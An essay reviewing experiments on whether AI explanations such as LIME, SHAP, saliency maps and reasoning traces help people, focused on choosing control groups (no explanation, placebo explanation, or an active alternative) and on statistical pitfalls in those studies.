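*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested several explanation methods against no-explanation groups. The 173 participants, about 25 to a group, saw hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. They guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident in that answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. During training, most groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation method had marked as important,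 but no group saw highlights in the test rounds.

No method reliably improved participants' guesses. With LIME explanations of the language model BERT, accuracy differed from the control group's by 0.0 points (confidence interval −5.5 to 5.4), which rules out a large gain but not a small one.

The editing task showed clearer differences. One of the models was linear, meaning it adds up a weight for each word. Participants who could see these weights lowered its confidence by 21.3 points during training, compared with 8.0 in the control group. After the weights were removed, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 6.0. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant at the 5% level in its text, but only at the 10% level in its table. So people were clearly better at manipulating the model while they could see the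 weights, but the evidence that they learned something lasting is weak.

For BERT, LIME did not help people edit in either the training or the test phase. Integrated gradients, another popular way of scoring words, helped only during training. Participants did best when they saw highlights from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, plus a list of the 20 words most typical of each class. They lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points in the test rounds, compared with 9.2 points for the control group.

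The failure of LIME is informative without a placebo. It also makes it less likely that the word lists helped merely by looking like an explanation, because people in the LIME group saw coloured words and gained nothing from them. A presence effect is still possible in principle, since people may work harder when they have more material.

### Reasoning traces

Companies often show users a language model's chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace) or a summary of it. Several teams have recently compared people who see a trace with people who see only the answer.

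In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups.

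| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. This does not support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%. The arguments for and against look promising, since they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference between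 two groups has a rough margin of error of 13 or 14 points, which is larger than most of the differences in the table.

Larger studies have found less benefit from traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test. People who saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning trusted the model and enjoyed the interaction more than people who saw only its answers, but scored no better. The researchers had predicted that any trace would improve performance. A third group, who saw full traces, scored worse, but that result is hard to interpret because the full traces came from a different model and participants had to press a button to see its answer. The researchers chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the traces may still have differed in quality, and some people may not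 have pressed the button.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions with a model's advice. The control group watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" instead of seeing the model's reasoning, so all groups knew that the model reasoned but differed in how much of the reasoning they saw. In the second half of the experiment, participants also received a rating of each candidate's personality and were told that the model did not have it. They then agreed with the model 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with a long one. The rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning and by 15.0 in the group with the long version. Part of that gap may exist because the reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy in the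 first half.

The long version swayed people hardly more than the brief one. The presence of reasoning may have mattered more than its content, or the content of the brief version may have been persuasive, since it still contained a complete argument for the model's advice. The comparison with no reasoning can't show which is true.

Explanations do not always make people more likely to trust wrong answers. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations relied on wrong answers no more than people who saw none. Those who saw explanations also had documents to check the answers against, and often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

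A no-explanation group is a fair comparison only if it can do the task. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in solutions and asked 50 people to find the faulty step. Participants found 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step traces and 60.0% in the answer-only format, which has little reasoning to search. It is more useful to compare the formats that show reasoning. Participants found only 57.1% of the errors when the model set out a plan first, although more of them chose that format as their favourite.

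### When a null result is enough

If a study finds that explanations don't help compared with giving none, and is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, a deployer can usually act on that result without a placebo group. The combined effect of an explanation's content and its presence is too small to matter, whatever each contributes. The FIDELITY trial had this kind of precision for knee surgery.

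The exception is when opposing effects cancel out. This may have happened in the Social Security experiment, where the informative explanations did better against the placebo than against no explanation. A deployer would still have had no good evidence for adding those explanations as they were. But a researcher would have been wrong to conclude that their content was useless, and might have looked for a better way to present it.

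Effects can also cancel out across items. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had only an AI-written explanation of the answer, and a third had selected passages. Accuracy was 85.7% with the article and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant. But the explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for the article group. These averages imply that the explanation group accepted about 98% of the right answers and caught about 40% of the wrong ones, while the article group accepted about 91% of the right answers and caught about 74% of the wrong ones.

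The overall result therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If each group kept accepting right answers and wrong answers at the rates it did in the study, the explanation group would be more accurate when 10% of the AI's answers were wrong (92% against 89%) and much less accurate when half were wrong (69% against 82%). The two groups would tie at an error rate of about 18%. Scoring right and wrong answers separately reveals this dependence, which a placebo group would not have done.

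Many studies look pragmatic because they have a no-explanation group, but the AI they test makes errors at a different rate from the one that would be deployed. Palod and colleagues sensibly made half of the AI's answers wrong to observe how people handled errors, but their overall accuracy figures do not apply to a model that is right 95% of the time. The control group must also get what users would have if the explanation were not deployed. Irons and colleagues gave one group an article that the explanation group did not see, so their comparison suits a company that would replace the article with an explanation, but not one that would show both.

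### When the cause of a benefit matters

Comparing explanations with no explanation can show that they help, but not why. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a language model's explanations, which improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The explanations may have shown them how the model reached its answer, taught them something about the question, or encouraged them to think longer. A company that only has to decide whether to switch the explanations on does not need to know why they helped, provided that a larger sample confirms the gain.

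The cause of the gain matters more when the company is choosing between methods. Suppose an expensive method produces the 8-point gain in the invented example. If 6 of those points would come with any plausible text, a much cheaper method might do nearly as well. To find out, the company would do better to test the methods side by side than to compare each with no explanation in a separate study, because the presence effect may differ between studies.

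It also matters whether the presence effect fades. Irons and colleagues' experiment took 17 minutes on average, and Arora and colleagues' took 90, whereas an employee may see a model's explanations every day for years. If people read carefully at first only because the explanations are new, the gain in the invented example could shrink from 8 points to 2. The content effect could also shrink if people stop reading, or grow as they learn how the model behaves. A longer trial with a no-explanation group would measure the lasting gain directly. A placebo group is most useful before such a trial is possible, because it shows how much of the early gain could be lost if the presence effect fades.

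Finally, anyone who claims that a method helps people understand a model is making a claim about why its explanations work. A gain over no explanation can't establish that claim. Similarly, in the CSAW trial, the shoulder patients' small gain over no treatment did not show that removing bone had helped them.

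## The case for comparing with an empty explanation

Some researchers give the control group an explanation without its content to find out whether that content makes a difference. They credit a method only with the gain beyond what the appearance of an explanation produces, which in the invented example is 2 points rather than 8.

After a small experiment with a nutrition app, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues recommended using an empty explanation as a baseline (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). In their chess study, Shymanski and colleagues went further and called the usual comparison with no explanation flawed, because they expected almost any coherent explanation to satisfy people more than none. If they are right, a study that measures satisfaction against only a no-explanation group will favour a new method almost regardless of its quality.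 Both teams took the idea of an empty explanation from a 1970s psychology experiment at a photocopier.

### The photocopier experiment

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people at a university library in New York. An experimenter waited until someone had put their papers on the photocopier and was about to pay, then asked to use it first. The researchers randomly assigned each person to hear one of three requests. One gave no reason, and another gave a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The third added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information because the request to use a photocopier already implied it. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information, and researchers who study AI explanations borrowed the word.

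The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows the share of people who agreed, with the number of people asked in brackets.

| Request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% (15) | 24% (25) |
| Empty reason | 93% (15) | 24% (25) |
| Real reason | 94% (16) | 42% (24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The real reason still seemed to help, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. Langer and colleagues thought that people routinely agree to a favour when given a reason, and examine the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

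These groups are very small. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that the 33-point gain from the empty reason for small favours has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is even weaker, because the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 19 points. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. The popular claim that any reason works as well as a good one relies on the first column alone.

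The design had other weaknesses. One of the two experimenters knew what the researchers hoped to find. The size of the favour also depended partly on how many pages the other person had brought, so people in the second column were more likely to have short jobs and may have been less willing to wait for anyone.

### Replications

Valerie Folkes reported three more photocopier experiments in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that people listened to the reason. The other two, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the 1978 results. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is probably true, but it makes the theory hard to test unless they can predict when people will be mindful.

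Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, found the same pattern of compliance but argued that compliance is a poor measure of whether people are thinking. Someone could notice that "I have to make copies" is an empty reason and still let a polite stranger copy five pages.

Heino, Knittle and colleagues reviewed several other attempts in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (2018). In a 2009 direct replication by Key and colleagues, an empty reason increased compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and a real one by 0.69, although the researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants. In two looser replications, the estimated effects of giving a reason ranged from 0.15 to 0.43.

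Heino and colleagues then ran their own test with 280 Finnish vocational students, who received daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Half got messages that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". They wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes over the week, compared with 4,909 for students whose messages gave no reason. The study was large enough to rule out all but a small effect. But the students had already agreed to wear the monitor, and some did not read the messages, so the result is weak evidence about requests made in person.

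An empty reason can evidently increase compliance in some circumstances, but nobody has established which ones. The photocopier experiment is therefore a good reason to include a placebo group in a study of AI explanations, but researchers can't reliably use it to predict how that group will behave.

### A nutrition app

Eiband and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people, all with a background in IT, to three groups of ten. Participants used a mock-up app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

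With the placebo explanations, the system asked for details such as age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real explanations described what the algorithm calculated from them, such as body mass index and minimum calorie intake, and showed how certain the system was about each recommendation. Afterwards, participants rated their trust and understanding on five-point scales.

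| Group (10 people each) | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Strongly agreed | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Placebo explanation | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Real explanation | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The second column includes the people who strongly agreed. Eiband and colleagues cautiously concluded that placebo and real explanations may produce similar levels of trust. Later papers often cite the study for this result.

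With ten people per group, however, failing to find a difference does not show that placebo and real explanations are equal. Four people in each group chose the salad, but the margin of error on that difference of zero is about 43 percentage points either way. A study of this size would also miss a true difference of half a standard deviation in the ratings about four times out of five. The median rating was in fact higher with real explanations on two of the eight questions about trust and understanding, and the same on the other six. Twice as many people in the real-explanation group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm.

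The gap between the placebo group and the group with no explanation is much larger and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the placebo text also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to the word "since". The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving the group with no explanation the same promise without a reason.

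### A mathematics website

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert of KU Leuven tested the same three conditions on a website that recommends mathematics exercises. Their 37 participants, aged 13 to 18, each solved five exercises and, after each exercise, saw three recommendations for the next one.

Twelve students saw real explanations, which said that the recommended exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need and showed a chart of how many attempts their peers had needed. Another 12 saw a placebo, which said that the website, Wiski, recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The other 13 saw the recommendations without any explanation.

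In this study, real explanations beat the placebo on a measure of trust that averaged students' answers about the website's competence, benevolence, integrity and transparency and about their own intention to return. A randomly chosen student from the real group would score higher on this measure than one from the placebo group about 77% of the time. But when the researchers asked students directly whether they trusted the recommendations, real explanations had no advantage, and the answers leaned towards the placebo.

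Part of the difference on the broader measure may be trivial, because students who saw a chart had an obvious reason to rate the website as more transparent. But the real group also gave higher ratings for competence, which is harder to explain this way. Ooge and colleagues tested eight measures in each comparison, so one or two of the significant results could be due to chance.

The placebo and no-explanation groups did not differ significantly in trust, but they had only 12 and 13 students, so this is no better evidence of equality than the nutrition study provides. Students given the placebo did accept more of the recommendations than students given no explanation.

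Most students noticed that the placebo was empty. One complained that the website "just says calculated by the algorithm", but another took the same sentence as a reason to trust the website. In the group with no explanation, two students seemed to believe they had received one. These comments show how students understood each control, which a researcher cannot tell from the wording alone.

The two teams disagree about using placebo explanations outside research. Eiband and colleagues suggested that an app could show them to new users until it has enough data for a real explanation. Ooge and colleagues advised against this because their placebo group gave the website the lowest median rating for integrity. That difference was not statistically significant. A simpler objection is that a placebo explanation tells users nothing, and some of them will notice.

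### Chess puzzles

The chess study was larger and measured learning as well as opinion. Shymanski and colleagues recruited online workers who knew the rules and gave them up to ten practice puzzles on two tactics, forks and pins. A fork attacks two pieces at once, and a pin stops a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. When a participant chose a wrong move, the computer assistant recommended the right one. In two of the three groups, it added an explanation, either a placebo ("This move is the most advantageous") or an "actionable" one that named the tactic. Participants then had up to five test puzzles without any help.

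The score for each puzzle was one divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds, so it rewarded both speed and accuracy. Every puzzle needed two correct moves. Someone who made no mistakes would score 0.129 if they finished in 30 seconds and 0.102 if they took 48.

| Group | People in the test | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
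| Placebo explanation | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable explanation | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test puzzles, people given actionable explanations did significantly better than the placebo group but not significantly better than people given no explanation. The placebo group had the best average score in practice and the worst in the test. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty sentences gave people confidence without teaching them anything.

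The test result is less reliable than the p-value of 0.024 implies. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the participant did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. Excluding these attempts was reasonable because some of the online workers were guessing, but the groups were then no longer exactly the ones created by random assignment. The researchers also appear to have treated each puzzle, rather than each person, as a separate data point. If so, the p-value is too low, because five puzzles completed by the same person are not independent.

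The satisfaction results come from 96 people, of whom 29 had no explanations, 32 had placebos and 35 had actionable explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session or the assistant, or in how much they thought the assistant had explained. If anything, people with no explanations were the most satisfied. The researchers suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

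The Social Security experiment also found no significant difference in satisfaction with the practice session between the placebo and no explanation. The researchers criticized no-explanation controls because they predicted that people would be more satisfied with any coherent explanation than with none, but neither study supports that prediction.

Satisfaction may still be related to learning. In the Social Security experiment, people who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice session (the correlation between error and satisfaction was −0.39). They gave their ratings after seeing how they had done, so they may have been judging the practice by their results. Although the ratings were not arbitrary, Shymanski and colleagues are right that such ratings are a poor way to compare explanations.

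In both studies, real explanations beat the placebo by more than they beat no explanation, even though people usually propose placebo controls as a stricter test. This makes sense if reading any explanation takes time or patience, because the placebo group has the same burden and the comparison cancels it out. But if the placebo did harm of its own, such as making people overconfident, the comparison would make the real explanations look better than they were.

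The choice of outcome measure also mattered. In the Social Security experiment, participants earned an accuracy bonus that fell by a quarter for each year of error. Participants given actionable explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than those given no explanation, but their average error was not significantly lower.

### Learning a task and understanding a model

In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. This let them control the wording, but it means the results show only that a good human explanation teaches people more than an empty one. They don't measure the quality of SHAP, saliency maps or any other explanation method.

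The explanations also taught people about the task rather than about the model. "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" is a fact about a chess position and would be just as useful coming from a human coach. One actionable explanation in the Social Security experiment was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments, which is true whether or not a computer recommends it.

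In these experiments, the model's answer was always right, so people who learned the task also learned to predict the model. When a model makes mistakes, learning the task is not enough. A person who has learned to spot forks will predict a chess program well when it plays correctly but will not foresee its blunders. To test whether explanations help people understand the model, a researcher would need to include positions where the program blunders, much as Hase and Bansal balanced their items between right and wrong outputs. The placebo would also have to teach the same tactics as the explanation, without describing how this particular program chooses its moves.

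### What empty explanations seem to change

The outcome closest to the one in the photocopier experiment is whether people accept a system's recommendation. Placebo explanations seem to have increased acceptance in both the nutrition and mathematics studies. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. The evidence is more mixed on whether placebos improve ratings of trust or satisfaction.

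The effect may also depend on who seems to be giving the reason. In a study by Liu, which Shymanski and colleagues summarise, placebo explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. Lee and colleagues found that placebos made human comment moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Langer's participants were answering a person standing next to them, so the effect may well be weaker on a screen.

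If empty explanations increase acceptance, a rise in acceptance is not evidence that people have understood anything. Eiband and colleagues quote Weller's worry that companies might use empty explanations to soothe users. A placebo group shows how much a particular measure can be manipulated this way. Confidence may be especially vulnerable. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) attribute a rise in confidence to the presence of an explanation rather than its content, though their participants were language models.

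Crediting a method only for its advantage over a placebo is probably too strict for systems that people use for a long time. Students noticed within five exercises that the Leuven placebo was empty. Employees who see empty explanations every day will presumably stop reading them, while a useful explanation may keep their attention. Some of the presence effect would then depend on the content, but researchers running a short experiment would credit it to the placebo.

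Even when a real explanation clearly outperforms a placebo, the comparison doesn't show which part of its content helped. The real explanations in the nutrition study described the algorithm and stated how certain it was. The four people who saw these explanations and chose the salad said they did so because the certainty was high. Showing only the certainty percentage next to the meal might have persuaded them just as well.

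## The case for comparing with a useful alternative

Comparing an explanation with nothing, or with an empty sentence, cannot show whether a simpler aid, such as the nutrition app's certainty percentage, would have worked as well. Some researchers therefore think both controls are too easy to beat. An explanation takes up limited time and attention that users could have spent on a more helpful aid. These researchers think a method should have to beat an active comparison, a group that gets other information that may help.

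Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, propose a procedure based on this view. Researchers should pick a real task, choose explanation methods and relevant aids that are not explanations, and test them all on that task. Chen and Talwalkar had become doubtful about explanations after earlier work with fraud analysts, in which those who saw explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter made no better decisions than those who saw only the model's score.

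The simplest alternative is the model's confidence. A researcher could also show people similar cases, highlighted text that matters for the task, a map of where other people looked, or an explanation from a rival method. Confidence and rival explanations describe the model, whereas highlighted text and human attention maps describe the task. An explanation that helps people less than highlighted text does may therefore still be the better guide to how the model behaves.

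### What saliency maps have had to beat

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found that the results depended heavily on what the maps were compared with.

| Comparison | How people did with saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Guessing, or randomly chosen image areas | Usually better, but often not in every condition |
| Model's output with no explanation | Of 47 studies, 55% found a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm (some found more than one) |
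| Maps of eye-catching areas, made without the model | Better at predicting the model, no better at classifying images |
| Model's confidence | Adding maps sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm |
| Human attention maps | Equal in one study, dependent on the method and the image in another |
| Similar examples and other types of explanation | Usually worse |
| Specialised maps, or maps combined with other explanations | Usually worse |

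Müller describes chance as perhaps the weakest baseline, maps made without the model as somewhat stronger, and human attention maps as much stronger. The order of the other rows is approximate.

A score above chance can mean very little. In one study, people had to pick the right label for an image from four options with names like "class 1", each with its own saliency map. Only the maps distinguished the options, so a score above chance showed just that the maps contained some information.

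Saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with another type of explanation or an extended saliency map. This result probably exaggerates their weakness, since Müller warns that researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of a new method. Müller's review also included studies regardless of quality, and only about half of its 68 studies reported statistical analyses of how well people performed.

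Studies that use the model's confidence as the comparison are hard to summarise because they test two different things. Some show one group the confidence and another group the confidence plus a map, to test whether the map adds anything. Others show one group only the confidence and another only the map, to test which is better to display if there is room for just one. A map that is not a good replacement for the confidence could still be worth adding to it.

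### Human attention maps

Human attention maps show which parts of an image or text people look at, as recorded by eye tracking, or mark as important when asked. In one study in Müller's review, people who saw only selected pieces of images classified the images equally well whether a saliency method or other people had chosen the pieces. Such results do not show that machine-made maps are generally worse than human ones.

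Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, made a similar comparison with text. They asked 40 people to explain answers to questions about short passages by highlighting words or writing a reason. Another 136 people judged an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, with human explanations, machine explanations or none. Participants rated human highlights as more helpful than machine highlights, but the groups' performance did not differ significantly. Participants shown integrated gradients, the lowest-rated machine method, performed best on average. People who trusted the AI less also did better, which is unsurprising given that half its answers were wrong.

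A human map contains no information about the model. If a model recognises dogs by the grass behind them, an accurate saliency map should mark the grass, but a human map will mark the dog. Human maps are therefore a demanding control when the task is to recognise the dog, but a poor standard for judging whether an explanation describes the model correctly.

Human maps could be a useful control in a forward simulation study. Unlike an empty placebo, a human map gives people knowledge about the task by showing which parts of an image matter, but it doesn't show what the model does. If people predict the model's output better with a saliency map than with a human map, the saliency map has probably helped them learn something about the model.

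### Highlighting what the task needs

An editor who assigns reviewers to a scientific paper may see a score for how closely each candidate's past work matches it. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what else would help editors choose. Because editors are hard to recruit, the researchers instead gave 271 online participants a news summary and three articles, and asked which article the summary came from. All participants saw a model's similarity score for each article.

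Each participant answered four easy questions and 12 hard ones. In the hard questions, the three articles shared a topic and differed only in details. The article with the highest score was the right one a third of the time, no better than guessing.

| Shown in addition to the scores | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| SHAP highlights of the words behind the score | 35.2% |
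| Key sentences chosen by a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

All three differences from the control group were statistically significant. A fifth group, whose highlights marked sentences that shared wording with the summary, also beat the control group. People who saw the sentences closest in meaning also answered hard questions faster, taking 33 seconds per question compared with 42 for the control group. Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful, including those the highlights had apparently misled.

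Highlighting relevant sentences, the useful alternative, produced a 12-point gain, which shows that highlighting can help people on this task. SHAP's 11-point loss therefore came from what it highlighted or how the highlights looked. With only the control group for comparison, readers might have concluded that any highlighting distracts people.

However, SHAP had little chance of winning. It showed which words produced the similarity score, but that score was useless on the hard questions, so an accurate account of it would tend to direct people to the wrong words. In one example, only the detail that river levels had risen identified the right article, and the SHAP highlights did not make it stand out. The researchers had also designed the winning highlights specifically for this task, which is the situation Müller warns about, although they registered their hypotheses in advance. Their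 result is good evidence that editors might benefit more from relevant passages than from SHAP, but it does not show whether SHAP helps people understand a model.

The groups' screens also looked different. SHAP highlighted individual words in two colours, while the better methods highlighted whole sentences and used matching colours to link them to the summary. People in the SHAP group were the most likely to complain of too many highlights, so a tidier display might have reduced the loss.

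### Changing only the numbers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the layout identical. The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value, the formula from game theory behind SHAP. The formula calculates a feature's share in a model's output by comparing the output with and without that feature, across every combination of the other features. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the researcher has to decide how to represent its absence.

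The meaning of "without" can change the explanation a good deal. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a customer's risk score for each late payment, and the customer has made 12. If "without" means no late payments, the 12 payments contribute 0.12 to the score. If it means an average customer's four late payments, they contribute 0.08. Other versions substitute values from real customers, or from customers who resemble this one.

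The researchers recruited 37 analysts, including fraud professionals, who reviewed financial and medical risk cases and made 3,735 decisions. The screen showed a risk score, a bar chart of the Shapley values and written reasons based on them. Only the content of the chart and the reasons differed between versions. Each analyst also reviewed some cases without an explanation.

No version made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those with no explanation. But three of the eight versions raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 49% to 58%. Analysts also found some versions much clearer than others. These differences must come from the content, since the layout never changed.

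The accuracy result is less precise than the number of decisions suggests. For the version with the best estimate, the odds of a correct decision are between 0.8 and 1.7 times the odds without an explanation, using a rough 95% confidence interval. An analyst who is right 80% of the time without explanations could be right 77% to 87% of the time with them. The audit therefore gives no reason to expect explanations to improve accuracy, though one version could still improve it modestly.

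### What a tie can mean

If the analysts had never worked without explanations, their similar accuracy with the eight versions could have meant either that all eight helped equally or that none helped. The no-explanation cases made it much more likely that none had helped.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when people saw LIME heat maps and by 8 points when they saw similar reviews. The confidence intervals overlapped, so a study of only these two methods would have found no clear winner, just as a comparison of the eight Shapley versions would have. Yet a company could reasonably use either aid for hotel reviews, while it has no evidence that any of the Shapley versions would improve its analysts' accuracy.

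That experiment also had a group whose heat maps highlighted random words, and their accuracy rose by 7 points. So if two methods perform equally well and both beat a no-explanation group, that still does not show that the content of either one helped.

A comparison between two methods can also be ambiguous when one clearly wins. In the matching experiment, the sentences closest in meaning beat SHAP by 23 points, but about half of that gap arose because SHAP made people perform worse than the control group. Without the control group, the winning method would have looked almost twice as helpful as it was.

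### Estimating how much there is to gain

Before running a trial, researchers can estimate whether any aid has room to improve people's decisions. The method in *Explanations are a Means to an End* starts with an imaginary, perfectly rational user. This user knows how often each combination of information on the screen occurs with each true answer and always makes the best decision that information allows, so nobody who sees the same information can do better on average.

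An explanation computed entirely from what is already on the screen cannot help this idealized user, who could have worked out anything it conveys. The model's confidence cannot help them either if they can see every feature the model uses. Such aids can help real people only because people miss things, so the method estimates how much they miss.

In an invented example, bank clerks approve or reject payments. The screen shows the amount, whether the delivery address is new, and a warning that the model gives for every large payment. Past records contain 100 payments.

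| Payment | Genuine | Fraudulent | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, familiar address | 42 | 3 | Approve |
| Small, new address | 5 | 10 | Reject |
| Large, familiar address | 10 | 5 | Approve |
| Large, new address | 3 | 22 | Reject |

The researcher first works out how much the information on the screen can improve decisions. Someone who knew only that 60 of the 100 payments were genuine would do best to approve them all and would be right 60 times. The rational user, who makes the best decision in each row, is right 42 + 10 + 10 + 22 = 84 times. The information can therefore add at most 24 correct decisions. If it could add only 2, no explanation could help much, and the researcher should find another task.

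Next, the researcher runs a pilot study without explanations to see how much of that value people already get. Suppose the clerks follow the warning, approving small payments and rejecting large ones. They are right 47 + 27 = 74 times, which leaves 10 correct decisions for an aid to add. Strictly, the method uses the score a rational user could reach from the clerks' decisions alone, which here is also 74. The two scores would differ if the clerks were wrong in a consistent way, because a rational user could then reverse their decisions.

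The researcher can now compare possible aids without showing them to anyone. Telling the clerks that the model warned about a payment because it was large would add no correct decisions, because they already base their decisions on size. A note that the address is new could add all 10, although it doesn't explain the model. SHAP and the relevant sentences differed in much the same way in the matching experiment.

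Finally, the researcher runs the trial. If an aid raises the clerks' score from 74 to 79, that is half of the available gain. Without the earlier steps, it would be hard to tell whether 5 points was a good result.

The method appears to work on at least one earlier experiment, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. According to the calculation, none of the four types of explanation contained much useful information that people's own decisions lacked, and in the experiment the explanations changed accuracy by only −2 to +1 percentage points. This agreement is encouraging, but the researchers made the calculation after the results were known, so it was not a prediction.

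The method is difficult to use more widely for two reasons. First, every image or long text is unique, so a simple calculation would credit the rational user with having memorised the right answers. The researchers deal with this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on new ones, but the estimate then depends on the grouping. Second, the method is a poor fit for forward simulation. If people can see all the features, the rational user can always predict the model's output, because the calculation assumes this user already knows how the model behaves, which is what the explanation is supposed to teach.

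Chen and Talwalkar describe a cheaper way to screen explanations: train a machine-learning model to find the right answer from everything a participant would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's accuracy, it probably adds little information for the task. When their group tried this on fraud detection, the result agreed with the disappointing results from the study of human analysts. But this test can miss explanations that help by directing people's attention to information they already have.

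### Whether both groups expect the same help

The main objection to active comparisons comes from research on brain training. In several studies, people who practised action video games improved more on tests of attention than people who spent the same time on slower games. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, argued that such a control group rules out a placebo effect only if both groups expect the same improvement.

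Both groups have to expect the same amount of improvement on the outcome the researcher measures. People who do crosswords may expect some benefit, but they probably expect less improvement on a memory test than people who have spent weeks training their memory.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies* describes two surveys, each of 200 people, that Boot and his colleagues ran. Participants watched a video of either an action game, *Unreal Tournament*, or a game that researchers often use as a control, *Tetris* or *The Sims*. They then saw the attention and perception tests and said whether they thought playing the game would improve their scores. People expected the action game to help more on exactly the tests where earlier studies had found that it did.

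Explanation studies could have the same problem. Someone who sees a detailed heat map may expect more help than someone who sees "87% confident", and may try harder. If the heat-map group does better, the researcher cannot tell how much of the gain came from the information in the map.

The survey evidence does not prove that expectations caused the gains from action games. People may be good at guessing which skills a game trains, in which case their expectations would match the results without causing them. Simons concluded only that claims for the training were "premature" until researchers had removed the difference in expectations.

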